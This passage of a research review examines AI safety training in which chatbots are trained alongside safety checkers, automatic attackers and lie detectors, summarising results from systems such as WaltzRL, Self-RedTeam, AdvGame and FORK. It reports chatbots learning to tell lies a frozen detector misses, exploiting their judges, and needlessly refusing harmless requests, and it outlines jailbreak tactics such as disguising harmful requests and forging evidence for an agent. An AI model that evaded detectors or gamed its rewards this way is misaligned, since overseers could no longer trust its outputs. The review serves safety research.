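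On OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look risky, the feedback model intervened in 29.9% of cases after the first stage and 43.1% after the second, even though the conversation model was refusing less. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, it intervened in only 6.7% of cases, compared with 42.6% before any training. Most users would therefore rarely wait for a second draft.

#### How it compares with a blocking filter

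The table averages results on three sets of attack prompts and two sets of harmless prompts that chatbots often refuse. Llama Guard 4 is Meta's standard safety classifier, which here replaced flagged replies with refusals.

| System | Unsafe replies to attacks | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original with Llama Guard 4 | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| Chatbot trained alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
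| Chatbot trained alone, with Llama Guard 4 | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Feedback between two untrained models | 13.4% | 12.7% |
| Trained feedback model, frozen chatbot | 5.1% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL, both models trained | 3.7% | 7.6% |

A blocking filter can only turn answers into refusals, so each false alarm deprives the user of an answer. In WaltzRL, a false alarm leads to a second draft, which may be just as good as the first. This difference matters because the trained feedback model's flags were right for only 60.6% of OR-Bench drafts. A filter that blocked replies based on those flags would be unusable, but WaltzRL refused only 9.9% of the same questions.

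Llama Guard 4 isn't the strongest possible baseline, though, because it wasn't trained on this chatbot's replies, while the feedback model was trained on thousands of them. A fairer baseline would be a blocking classifier trained on the same drafts and labels, but Zhang and colleagues didn't include one.

The wording of the suggestions also matters. In another test, the researchers gave the untrained chatbot a stock sentence telling it to avoid unsafe content or to avoid refusing, chosen according to the correct verdict on its draft. This left 7.0% unsafe replies and 16.6% needless refusals. The trained feedback model did better with the same chatbot (5.1% and 14.2%), even though some of its flags were wrong, apparently because a chatbot that has just refused needs a reason to change its answer.

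The reward can still credit a useless suggestion if the second attempt happens to be better. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026), which trains a writer and a critic in alternating rounds, uses a stricter rule. The critic earns credit only if its criticism identifies a real weakness, the writer follows it, and the new text improves on that point. This rule would also suit a safety checker, though the method isn't aimed at safety.

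#### Which model needed to keep learning?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether training both models was worthwhile by comparing their full system with a version in which they trained only the checker and kept the chatbot frozen. The full system's rate of unsafe replies was 1.4 percentage points lower, and it made about half as many needless refusals. This is good evidence for training the chatbot as well as the checker.

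The opposite experiment, in which the feedback model stops learning after the first stage and the chatbot continues, matters more for co-training, but the study doesn't include it. The nearest comparison is the chatbot trained alone, which had no checker when answering users, so the results don't show that the checker has to keep learning. Its flags hardly changed in the joint stage, going from 71.4% to 70.1% correct on attack prompts and from 58.3% to 60.6% on OR-Bench. The drafts changed at the same time, so even these small differences are hard to interpret.

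WaltzRL used WildGuard both to supply the rewards and to grade the tests. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* avoided this circularity. *DACE* (2026), which trained a chatbot against an attacker with a fixed judge, gives some idea of how much it matters. With WildGuard as the training judge and Qwen3Guard as the test judge, 7.4% of attacks from the WildJailbreak collection succeeded. When Qwen3Guard did both jobs, the figure was 6.8%, and a rival method's was 19.8%. Most of WaltzRL's improvement would probably remain with a different judge too.

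WaltzRL's gains carried over to new prompts. On FORTRESS, a collection of prompts not used in training, unsafe replies fell from 40.4% to 6.2%. However, all the attacks were fixed in advance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to a system are more successful. The training barely reduced the conversation model's general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 68%, and its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 34.8% to 33.8%.

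### TriPlay-RL: a checker that also sets the reward

*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full co-training loop. It uses three separate copies of a Qwen3 model as an attacker, a chatbot and an evaluator. Each iteration updates them one at a time in that order, keeping the other two fixed.

The evaluator sorts replies into three classes, and the chatbot receives a reward of −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a reply that is safe and helpful. The evaluator then learns from replies that the chatbot and several other models gave to the attacker's prompts. A group of safety models votes on whether each reply is safe, and a second group helps decide whether it is useful or only a refusal.

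Because of these outside votes, the training does not rely entirely on signals that the chatbot and checker generate themselves. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit their rewards, reports that evaluators trained only on self-generated signals often fail to become reliable. It also warns that a model and an evaluator that learn together can develop a new, better-hidden form of cheating. The votes guard against this only where the voting models recognise the unsafe replies.

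The chatbot became much safer on standard tests. Over ten iterations, the attack success rate of the 14-billion-parameter version fell from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench, a test built from regulations and company policies, and from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, though the rates sometimes rose between iterations. On four tests of coding, science, mathematics and instruction following, this version scored within one point of the original. Tan and colleagues suggest that rewarding helpful replies prevented a larger loss. They didn't measure needless refusals of harmless prompts, so whether the design prevents them is still untested.

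On a test of 3,000 replies, the evaluator's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 56.2% for the 4-billion version, from 54.9% to 64.3% for the 8-billion version, and from 97.0% to 98.2% for the 14-billion version. Tan and colleagues don't explain the large gap between the two larger models. Guessing would get about a third right if the classes were equally common, so the smaller evaluators were poor judges, yet the chatbots they trained also became safer. One possible reason is that many of their errors were between refusals and helpful replies, which would do little harm to safety. The study reports only overall accuracy, not the recall on unsafe replies that would settle this.

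The test is also easier than the evaluator's real job. The researchers prompted an ordinary Qwen3-8B model to write replies of each type and kept only those whose type a second labelling confirmed, which removed the ambiguous cases. The test also includes none of the trained chatbot's own replies, where a blind spot created by the training would show up. The researchers warn that a closed loop may amplify the evaluator's errors from one iteration to the next, but they didn't check whether this happened.

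They also did not run the loop with a frozen evaluator. They compared the attacker with one trained outside the loop, whose prompts became far more repetitive, but that comparison covers only the attacks, not the checking of replies.

Other recent work trains only the checker. *CompanionSafe* (2026) trains a reply classifier on unsafe conversations with companion chatbots, which play a character or a friend. It cuts each conversation right after the first unsafe reply to make an unsafe example, and one reply earlier to make a safe one. These pairs serve the same purpose as HaloGuard's matched pairs, and a co-training loop could prepare its data in the same way.

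### One set of weights or two

The best argument for shared weights is PAD's finding that training the model to judge replies also improved the replies it wrote. DIRECTOR, the earlier network that writes and scores text together, likewise did better on safety when both tasks trained its shared layers. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) still uses this approach. A model samples several of its own answers to each prompt, a stronger model judges them against written safety rules, and the first model learns to produce such judgments itself.

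The drawback is that if a chatbot hasn't learned that two cleaning products react dangerously, it may recommend mixing them and then approve its own advice. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that PAD's self-check still missed unsafe replies under some rules, and they suggest that rules on physical harm, privacy and property need expert knowledge. In the opposite failure, which occurred under several rules, the chatbot correctly classified its rewritten reply as unsafe but couldn't write a safe one.

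Separate weights don't guarantee independence either. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker has to fool both of WaltzRL's models, but both began as the same Llama model and probably inherited many of the same weaknesses. All three models in TriPlay-RL also began as the same model, and Tan and colleagues say they haven't tried mixing different ones. A checker from another developer, trained on other data, would be a better safeguard against shared mistakes.

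Tan and colleagues also leave open whether one model could play all three of their roles. They expect that training a model to attack would make it less safe, which is a good reason to keep the attacker separate, as PAD does. The objection is much weaker against having one model both write and check replies, since both tasks depend on knowing what is unsafe.

Nobody has trained both designs on the same data, so the choice between them rests on these indirect arguments. Separate models seem the better default where memory allows. A developer could still get PAD's benefit by teaching the chatbot to judge replies as an extra training task, while a different model does the screening. Separate models also let the developer freeze the checker and keep training the chatbot, which PAD doesn't allow because the same weights check and write the replies.

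### The three systems compared

| | PAD | WaltzRL | TriPlay-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot and checker | Shared weights | Separate weights | Separate weights |
| Label source | ShieldLM | WildGuard and the known type of prompt | Votes by several models |
| Rounds | Three chatbot updates | Both models updated at every step of the joint stage | Ten iterations for the 14-billion chatbot |
| Unsafe replies | 35.3% to 11.9%, without checks | 26.5% to 3.7%, with feedback | 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench |
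| Gain per round | 7.0, 15.9 and 0.6 percentage points | No separate rounds to compare | About 1 percentage point on average |
| Helpfulness | Rejected queries fell from 39.2% to 11.25% | Needless refusals fell from 25.7% to 7.6% | Little change on reasoning tests, refusals not measured |

The shares of unsafe replies can't be used to rank the systems, because the attacks, judges and starting models all differ. WaltzRL has the best evidence on helpfulness, since it is the only one tested on harmless questions that chatbots tend to refuse. PAD shows most clearly how results change over successive rounds, but its two experiments give different results for when the gains stop.

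All three systems continue training from their latest weights, although restarting worked better in Wolf and colleagues' experiments with repeated rounds. *CHILLGuard*, whose loop trains a classifier against a model that rewrites prompts, instead retrains its classifier from scratch each time to prevent overfitting. Trying a similar reset in PAD would take little compute because each update is short.

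In all three, other models supply the training labels. The chatbots became safer according to those models and a few others, by margins too large to be due to chance. But no people graded the replies, and no experiment compared a checker that kept learning with one that had stopped. The evidence for co-training's specific advantage, that an updated checker catches what a frozen one would miss, therefore comes mainly from theory and from experiments outside safety.

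## Experiments in which an automatic attacker supplies the hard cases

As a chatbot or its classifier improves, its developers need harder prompts to expose its mistakes, and people are slow to write them. Reusing a fixed collection takes less work, but the prompts stop being difficult once the model has learned from them. Many researchers therefore train another model, called an attacker, to find inputs that the current chatbot or classifier handles badly.

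The experiments differ in which models learn. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, which trains an attacker and a chatbot but keeps the judge of their exchanges fixed. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) do the same with AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Other experiments leave out the chatbot. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a classifier, DuoGuard, together with a model that writes examples for it, and *CHILLGuard* adapts their method to Chinese. In *FORK*, Man, Shang and colleagues (2026) set an attacker against a guardrail, a model that checks what an AI agent is about to do or say.

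| System | What learns | Who decides what is unsafe | What the judge or classifier reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model, as both attacker and chatbot | WildGuard, frozen | Prompts and the chatbot's replies, during training only |
| AdvGame | Separate attacker and chatbot | A frozen language model that compares replies | The chatbot's replies, during training only |
| DuoGuard | Example writer and classifier | Labels on the original examples, plus a model's check | Single texts (the new examples are prompts) |
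| CHILLGuard | Example writer, once, and classifier | A vote by four models on the original examples | Prompts in training, prompts and replies in tests |
| FORK | Written rules for attacker and guardrail | A program that checks what happened | An agent's tool calls and replies |

None of the five experiments trains a chatbot together with the classifier that screens its replies, so each provides evidence about only part of that process.

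### Self-RedTeam: one model attacks and answers

Self-RedTeam begins with 26,000 plain prompts, half of them harmful requests and half harmless ones that resemble them. Half of each kind go straight to the chatbot. For the rest, the same model first plays the attacker, rewriting harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten prompts under different instructions, without access to the attacker's reasoning.

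WildGuard decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The rewards follow from these verdicts:

- The chatbot gains a fixed amount for a safe reply and loses it for a harmful one.
- It gains a further amount for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount if it does the opposite.
- The attacker receives the reverse of both, plus a bonus if its rewrite stays as harmful or as harmless as the original.
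- Both roles earn a little for following the required format.

A chatbot that refused everything would lose points for refusing on every harmless prompt.

On the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, training cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 37.2% on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak and from 13.1% to 6.4% on those from HarmBench. The chatbot still answered 96.9% of harmless prompts written to look harmful, down from 99.2%. It stayed generally useful only because the developers mixed in ordinary training on the model's own earlier answers. Without that, its score on AlpacaEval, the test of everyday requests, fell from 36.9% to 21.0%. X-Teaming, an automatic attack that plans over several turns, still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

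An attacker also produces more varied attacks when its target keeps changing. When the developers trained the attacker against a chatbot that never learned, as a comparison, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using a single tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This makes sense because a frozen chatbot never fixes a weakness, so the attacker can keep exploiting the first one it finds.

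The benefit of this variety to the chatbot is less clear. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against a version trained without an attacker and 37.2% of the time against the self-play version, but the two versions were about equal on DAN, a collection of jailbreak prompts found in the wild. The version without an attacker also seems to have trained only on plain prompts, so its weaker result on WildJailbreak may show that chatbots need to see disguised requests, whether or not the attacker writing them keeps learning.

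### What the safety theorem proves

Self-RedTeam includes a theorem about a simplified version of the game, in which the attacker tries to lower the average score that a reward model gives the chatbot's replies, and the chatbot tries to raise it. An unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe one scores between 0 and 1, with 0 for a plain refusal. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, the chatbot's reply to every possible prompt is safe according to the reward model.

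The proof is short:

1. Suppose that at equilibrium some prompt gets a reply that scores −1.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the chatbot's average to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the chatbot's average is already −1.
3. The chatbot could refuse everything and score at least 0.
4. It could therefore do better by changing alone, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

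These steps don't require the reward model to be right. If it gave every reply 0.5, any chatbot would satisfy the theorem, including one that explained how to build a bomb. Real reward models have smaller blind spots, but the theorem doesn't protect against those either. A chatbot trained to equilibrium against its own filter would pass it every time, as would one that had learned to evade it completely.

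The proof also assumes that the chatbot gives one fixed reply to each prompt, whereas real chatbots sample their replies. With sampling, the same steps show only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. The chatbot would meet that condition on a prompt even if half its replies were perfect and the other half unsafe.

Some of the best evidence on how far Self-RedTeam's gains depend on the judge comes from a rival team. Paulus and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter version with GPT-4o as the judge. On WildJailbreak they measured a fall from 69.6% to 41.1%, while Self-RedTeam's developers had reported a fall from 86.4% to 48.9%. On DAN they measured 36.3% both before and after, while the developers had reported a fall from 39.0% to 22.2%. Most of the improvement seems to be real, but at least one result depended on how the replies were graded.

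### AdvGame: separate models and a judge that compares

AdvGame gives the attacker and the chatbot separate weights. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on request is bound to be unsafe as a chatbot. Conversely, one of their starting models refused to write attacks because of its safety training, so they used a version with that training removed.

AdvGame also changes the attacker's goal. Its attacker succeeds when the chatbot complies with a harmful request or avoids answering a harmless one. If the attacker won whenever the chatbot did badly, it could win by making the chatbot produce gibberish, which would teach the chatbot little about safety. AdvGame's chatbot learns to answer harmless requests and to respond to harmful ones with safe information on a related subject.

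For each starting prompt, the attacker writes two versions and the chatbot writes two replies to each. A larger language model then picks the better reply and the more successful attack, and the attacker and chatbot learn from those choices through a form of DPO. An attack that changes the meaning of the original request always loses to one that preserves it.

The judge compares replies because, as Paulus and colleagues argue, language models are poor at giving absolute scores, and deciding which of two replies is better is easier. Safety has no agreed scale, so a score of 7 may mean different things in different contexts, and the chatbot can learn to produce whatever happens to score well.

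To test this, they had the judge score each reply separately and treated the higher-scoring reply as the winner. Both versions of the chatbot therefore learned from pairs, and the only difference was whether the judge saw the two replies side by side. The table gives attack success rates, graded by GPT-4o, for versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model. It also gives their results on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness.

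| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 55.5% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 52.2% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker not trained to win | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8% |
| AdvGame, replies scored separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3% |
| AdvGame, no averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6% |

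Separate scoring roughly doubled or tripled the success rates, even though it had looked like the better method during training, when its rewards on validation prompts were higher. Such a gap is typical of a chatbot that has learned to exploit its judge, but the two reward curves came from different judging methods and aren't strictly comparable.

Training the attacker helped less than either of the other two choices. It halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The biggest improvement came from generating the training examples with a running average of each model's recent weights instead of its latest weights. AdvGame's results are therefore probably not due mainly to training the attacker and chatbot against each other.

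AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam calls for similar caution because AdvGame used a larger judge and more computing power. Its judge had 32 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for Self-RedTeam's judge, WildGuard. Each AdvGame run could use sixteen processors for up to 48 hours, compared with four for two to four hours. Still, AdvGame's chatbot also did better against attacks that adapt to the chatbot. PAIR, a program that keeps refining its prompt, succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame's chatbot, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam's and 45.0% against the original.

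The training increased over-refusal much more in some models than in others. The Qwen chatbot in the table answered 94.4% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts that look harmful, down from 100%. A Llama chatbot trained the same way dropped from 98.8% to 69.9%.

Comparing two replies is useful for training a generator, but a reply classifier has to pass or block each reply on its own. Comparison also produces a winner when both replies are unsafe, so it can reward the one whose harm is less obvious.

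### Writing hard examples for a classifier

DuoGuard reads one text at a time, which can be a prompt or a reply. Its training starts from about two million labelled texts in English, French, German and Spanish, 81% of them English. An uncensored language model takes one of these texts and writes new prompts in the same spirit, often in another language. The examples that the classifier gets wrong join its training data, and the writer learns by DPO to produce more like them. Deng and colleagues express this as

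min over classifier, max over writer: E[ −log P(correct label | new text) ] − β KL(writer ‖ original writer)

Alternating updates provably converge to an equilibrium of this game if each model finds its best possible response at every turn, the labels are correct, and β is large enough. A large β keeps the attacker close to its starting point, so the guarantee applies when the attacker can't adapt very much.

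Keeping the labels correct is the hard part in practice. Each new text inherits the label of the text it came from, and the writer gets different instructions for safe and unsafe examples. But the writer is rewarded when the classifier disagrees with the label, which can happen because the example is hard or because the label is wrong. For example, the writer would be rewarded for a harmless prompt labeled unsafe if the classifier correctly judged it safe. To limit this, Deng and colleagues have the original version of the writer, before this training, rate how harmful each new text is from 1 to 5. They keep "safe" texts rated 2 or lower and "unsafe" texts rated 3 or higher. They also drop refusals and texts much longer or shorter than the original. The check is sensible, but the rater may make the same mistakes as the writer because both come from the same model.

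The finished classifier has 500 million parameters and averaged an F1 of 74.9% on six English tests, compared with 63.4% for Llama Guard 3, which is sixteen times larger. It scored higher on four of the tests and lower on two. It was also trained on examples from two of the four it won, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which probably helped.

Deng and colleagues show the gain per iteration only in a graph. They write that the other languages improved substantially after the first iteration, especially Spanish and German, and had narrowed the gap with English by the second. Only 13% of the new examples in the first iteration were in English. Much of the gain may therefore come from making up for a shortage of non-English data, and easier examples might have done the same.

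CHILLGuard separates these effects better. The developers train its first version on 405,007 examples. Four language models vote on whether each original example is safe, and a fifth breaks ties. For the next version, a rewriting model not yet trained to fool the classifier rewrites each example four times. The developers then train that model to favour rewrites that fooled the classifier, and retrain the classifier on a fresh set of rewrites. The table gives F1 on CHILLGuard's own test, which consists of prompts.

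| Classifier size | Original examples | With rewrites by the untrained writer | With rewrites by the trained writer | Writer trained with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 63.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% | 72.6% |
| 4 billion | 79.9% | 85.5% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| 8 billion | 78.9% | 84.4% | 89.8% | 88.9% |

Adding rewrites without any adversarial training raised F1 by 5.5 to 13.6 points. Training the writer added another 4 to 5.4 points. But the last column shows that with ordinary DPO, the smallest classifier ended up almost five points worse than with the untrained writer. The developers' own version of DPO avoided this by adjusting the KL penalty according to how well the writer already distinguished good examples from bad ones.

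These gains may not carry over fully to replies. The largest CHILLGuard averaged an F1 of 77.1% on six collections of Chinese prompts, compared with 55.9% for Llama Guard 3. On three collections of replies, it averaged 79.2%, below Llama Guard 3's 83.3%. One of the six prompt collections was also CHILLGuard's own test, which was produced the same way as its training data. Developers who want to screen replies should probably generate hard replies, even though hard prompts are easier to produce.

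### FORK: every attacker against every guardrail

The guardrail in FORK protects an AI agent that can take actions such as making payments. It approves or rejects each tool call or reply before it takes effect, and sends the agent a message with each rejection. The attacker can read that message too. Suppose a user asks the agent to increase a rent payment after a notice from the landlord, and the attacker has added a false account number to the notice. A bare refusal stops the theft, but the agent may also give up on paying the rent. If the guardrail explains its rule, the attacker learns what evidence to forge. FORK tries to learn messages that help the agent without helping the attacker.

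Each side keeps a collection of written rules, which a language model revises after studying what succeeded and failed. No model weights change. The training material is 65 pairs of tasks, each pair with a harmless goal and a harmful one in the same setting. A program inspects the simulated bank account or calendar to see whether either goal was achieved. An attacker can't fool this program with clever wording, so FORK has the most reliable labels of the five systems.

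Man and colleagues updated the attacker and the guardrail in turn, four times each. They kept every version and tested every attacker against every guardrail, allowing five attempts at each harmful goal. Testing a guardrail against only the latest attacker could be misleading, because that attacker might be weak or the guardrail might have lost its ability to stop an earlier one, as can happen when alternating training goes in cycles.

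The attackers' average success rate was 51.0% against the initial guardrail, 36.5% after the guardrail's first update and 32.7% after its second. Against later versions, it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The attackers were still improving, but each attacker update added only about one to three successes on the 65 tasks against the guardrail it faced. No attacker was strongest against every guardrail, which supports keeping the old attackers.

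These percentages come from the training data. Both sides had learned from the same 65 pairs, and Man and colleagues also used the results to choose which guardrail to deploy. The figures show when learning slowed, but they don't measure how well the guardrail handles unfamiliar tasks.

The researchers adapted 677 published scenarios. They compared guardrails with and without the learned rules on the scenarios that had a legitimate user to protect, using the same agent and guardrail models as in training.

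| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 73.8% |
| No learned rules, fixed refusal message | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| No learned rules, explains its refusals | 39.3% | 60.1% |
| Learned rules | 31.1% | 68.4% |
| Rules learned against an attacker that never improved | 35.8% | 64.2% |

The learned rules made the explanations much safer, but they didn't make the guardrail safer than one that gave no explanations. Their main benefit was that the agent finished more of its legitimate work. Each trained version comes from a single run, so the 4.7-point difference between an improving attacker and a static one is suggestive at best.

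### When further rounds stop paying off

FORK shows diminishing returns most clearly, with nearly all of the guardrail's gain coming in two updates. DuoGuard's graph fits the same pattern. PAD's third update helped in one experiment and made little difference in another. The two largest CHILLGuard classifiers gained roughly as much from the trained writer as from the untrained one, but CHILLGuard trained the writer only once, so it did not test the effect of more rounds.

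FORK's curve flattened while about a third of the attacks were still succeeding, so many weaknesses can remain after progress levels off. The small set of training tasks may have limited progress, or a fixed model may only be able to apply written rules so well. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Man and colleagues gave the same rules to a stronger guardrail model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks' success rate on new scenarios fell from 31.1% to 22.1%. That drop is slightly larger than the whole improvement from learning the rules, measured against the untrained guardrail that explained its refusals. After two or three rounds, a developer may gain more from a better model or more varied training tasks than from further rounds.

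### Using an attacker to test a reply filter

Automatic attackers are good at bringing out bad behaviour, but something still has to recognise it. Self-RedTeam and AdvGame reward the attacker when a fixed judge flags a failure. If the judge misses an unsafe reply, the attacker gets no reward for it and so isn't trained to find more like it. Such an attacker will therefore tend not to find the kinds of unsafe reply that the judge misses, which are the cases a developer of a reply filter most needs.

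FORK's attacker has a more useful goal, because it succeeds only when a harmful action gets past the guardrail and a separate program confirms the harm. A reply filter could use the same design by rewarding the attacker for replies that the classifier passes and an independent label source marks as unsafe. No program can check a paragraph of chemistry for harm the way FORK's can check a bank balance, so the labels would have to come from people or another model. These five experiments don't show how well that would work, or whether a reply classifier that kept learning would keep up with a chatbot trained against it.

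## Experiments on whether the chatbot becomes safe or learns to evade the detector

PAD, WaltzRL and TriPlay-RL didn't test whether their chatbots learned to evade the detector. The best evidence on that risk comes from related problems where researchers could check the truth independently, such as lies about a supplied text and wrong answers in mathematics.

### Labels that a lie detector influenced

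For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 paired replies. Each example has background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply reports the incident and the deceptive one denies it. A reply counts as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradict it, which leaves little room for dispute about the labels.

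The experiment imitates a company that can't afford to check everything. Its cheap labellers prefer lies to the truth unless someone warns them. Its expensive labellers recognise lies but can review only some of the replies, and a lie detector chooses which ones. Cundy and Gleave simulated both groups with fixed rewards of 2 for an undetected lie, 1 for the truth and −1 for a detected lie. They then converted the rewards into choices between the two replies, so that an undetected lie beats the truth about 73% of the time. (By the same formula a detected lie would win about 12% of the time, although the paper gives 5%.)

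The detector is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the original language model as that model processes a reply. The researchers trained the detector on 5% of the examples and then froze it. It never reads the activations of the chatbot being trained, so, as with a reply classifier, the chatbot can change the detector's output only by writing different words.

### When lying pays

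Suppose the detector catches a share t of all lies and is equally likely to catch any of them. The average reward for a lie is then

2 × (1 − t) + (−1) × t = 2 − 3t

Telling the truth earns 1, so lying earns more only when 2 − 3t is greater than 1, meaning t is below one third. Even the weakest detector setting in the study caught about 35% of lies, so by this calculation the chatbot should have learned to tell the truth in every run.

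More generally, if the reward is U for an undetected lie, T for the truth and D for a detected lie, lying has the higher average reward when the detection rate t is below (U − T) / (U − D). Changing the penalty from −1 to −4 would lower this threshold from one third to one sixth. If U were no greater than T, lying would never have the higher average reward. Training can favor unsafe replies in a similar way, because a user who asks for something harmful may well rate an answer above a refusal, and a quality score trained on such ratings would be higher for the answer.

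The calculation's weak point is its assumption that every lie is equally easy to catch. If the detector always misses one kind of lie, that kind earns 2 every time, however high the average recall or heavy the penalty. A chatbot that can tell which lies the detector misses therefore has a reason to lie at any recall below 100%, and the one-third rule applies only to a chatbot that can't.

### What the chatbots learned

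Cundy and Gleave trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot wrote its own replies, and a reward model trained on the simulated choices scored them. In DPO, the chatbot learned only from the fixed pairs in the dataset, without writing replies of its own. GPT-4o, which had agreed with human labels 91% of the time in a separate check, then judged whether the trained chatbots' replies were deceptive.

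The table shows results for three of the trained chatbots, each tested on 100 prompts, and for the original model. The third column gives the values calculated with the formula above.

| Training | Detector's recall | Average reward for a lie if all were equally easy to catch | Deceptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | not used | 22% |
| Reinforcement learning | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
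| Reinforcement learning | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

With the 57% detector, the chatbot learned to tell lies that the detector misses. It lied almost every time, although lies of average detectability would have earned much less reward than the truth. Across the reinforcement-learning runs, deception rose abruptly to more than 85% once recall fell below about 70%. With DPO, it rose gradually and stayed under 25% at realistic recalls. But the original model already lied in 22% of its replies, so some of the DPO chatbots were not much more honest than it was.

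When the detector's recall was about 70%, a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in around 90% of replies, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. At a recall of about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

A more accurate reward model made the chatbot harder to keep honest. When the researchers trained a reward model on the exact rewards instead of the noisy choices, the chatbot needed a detector with a recall of about 75% to stay mostly honest, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. These thresholds are approximate, because the ordinary model's was nearer 70% in the main results. The more accurate model had learned more precisely which lies the detector misses. Runs with chatbots of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size, though larger chatbots may also find such gaps more easily.

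Higher recall also means more false positives. This detector caught about 68% of lies at a false positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at a rate of 1%. To catch more than 99%, it had to flag over 10% of truthful replies. A company that wants to disturb almost no ordinary users, as Anthropic did when it set its thresholds, would choose a setting near the first, where reinforcement learning often produced chatbots that lied. The company could use a stricter threshold for training than for blocking, though, because nobody is waiting for an answer during training.

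In the main experiment, a false alarm only sent the truthful reply to an expensive labeller, who gave it its normal reward. Cundy and Gleave also tried a version without these reviews, in which every flagged reply got a reward of −1. This is closer to how developers usually train against a reply classifier, and in a typical setup it would save 48,600 reviews. Results were similar at recalls up to about 90%, but at higher recalls, where false alarms were common, deception increased again. They suspect that the wrongly flagged replies gave the reward model extra information about the detector. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that a developer can't make training safe just by lowering the threshold until recall looks high enough.

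Because the detector was frozen, the experiment covers only the generator's half of a co-training round. In a full round, the expensive labellers would have reviewed a sample of the new lies, and the detector would have learned from them. The chatbot might then have become honest or moved on to other lies. There is some reason for optimism, because the detector still held useful information after the chatbot had learned to evade it. Many lies from the chatbot trained with the 57% detector scored below the detector's threshold but well above the truthful replies, so a lower threshold would have caught them, with more false alarms. Nobody has tested how much of that information would remain after another round of training against the lower threshold.

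### Whether detectors still work after training

In a smaller experiment, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) measured several detectors after training instead of one. A model with 1 billion parameters and no safety training wrote five replies to each abusive comment. A detector picked the least and most toxic replies, and the model learned from these pairs by DPO. The detector was an ordinary text classifier, a single probe or a set of ten probes. Probes are small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

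The researchers then tested two held-out probes and two new probes trained afterwards on the changed model. They report AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic reply higher than a random non-toxic one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

| Detector used in training | Toxic replies | AUC of held-out probes | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
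| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

The untrained model gave toxic replies to 23% of the prompts, so all three versions reduced toxicity. The probes were noticeably worse at detecting the remaining toxicity after the model was trained against the text classifier, but they still worked well after it was trained against probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference learning on probe scores favors preserving the internal features that the probes use.

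The weaker detection in the first row could be evasion, or training could have removed the obvious toxic replies and left the difficult ones, as in the earlier example with 800 detectable replies and 200 undetectable ones. The text classifier was also used to label which replies were toxic in the test. If the model had learned to write toxic replies that this classifier misses, any that a probe caught would have counted as false positives. Human judges could have distinguished between these explanations.

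Wehner and Fritz conclude that retraining probes restores high accuracy. That was true in a companion experiment with supervised fine-tuning, where new probes reached an AUC of at least 0.957. But the new probes did worst on the model trained against the text classifier, which is the closest case to co-training with a reply classifier. Each result comes from a single run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the difference between 11% and 14% is three replies. The experiment is more useful as an example of what to measure than as evidence that training on detectors is safe.

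### Frozen and updated evaluators compared

The clearest comparison between a frozen evaluator and an updated one comes from *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train small language models to solve math problems. A reward model estimated whether each solution was correct, given the problem and a reference answer. One version kept the reward model frozen, another updated it at every training step, and a third replaced it with a program that compares the final answer with the reference.

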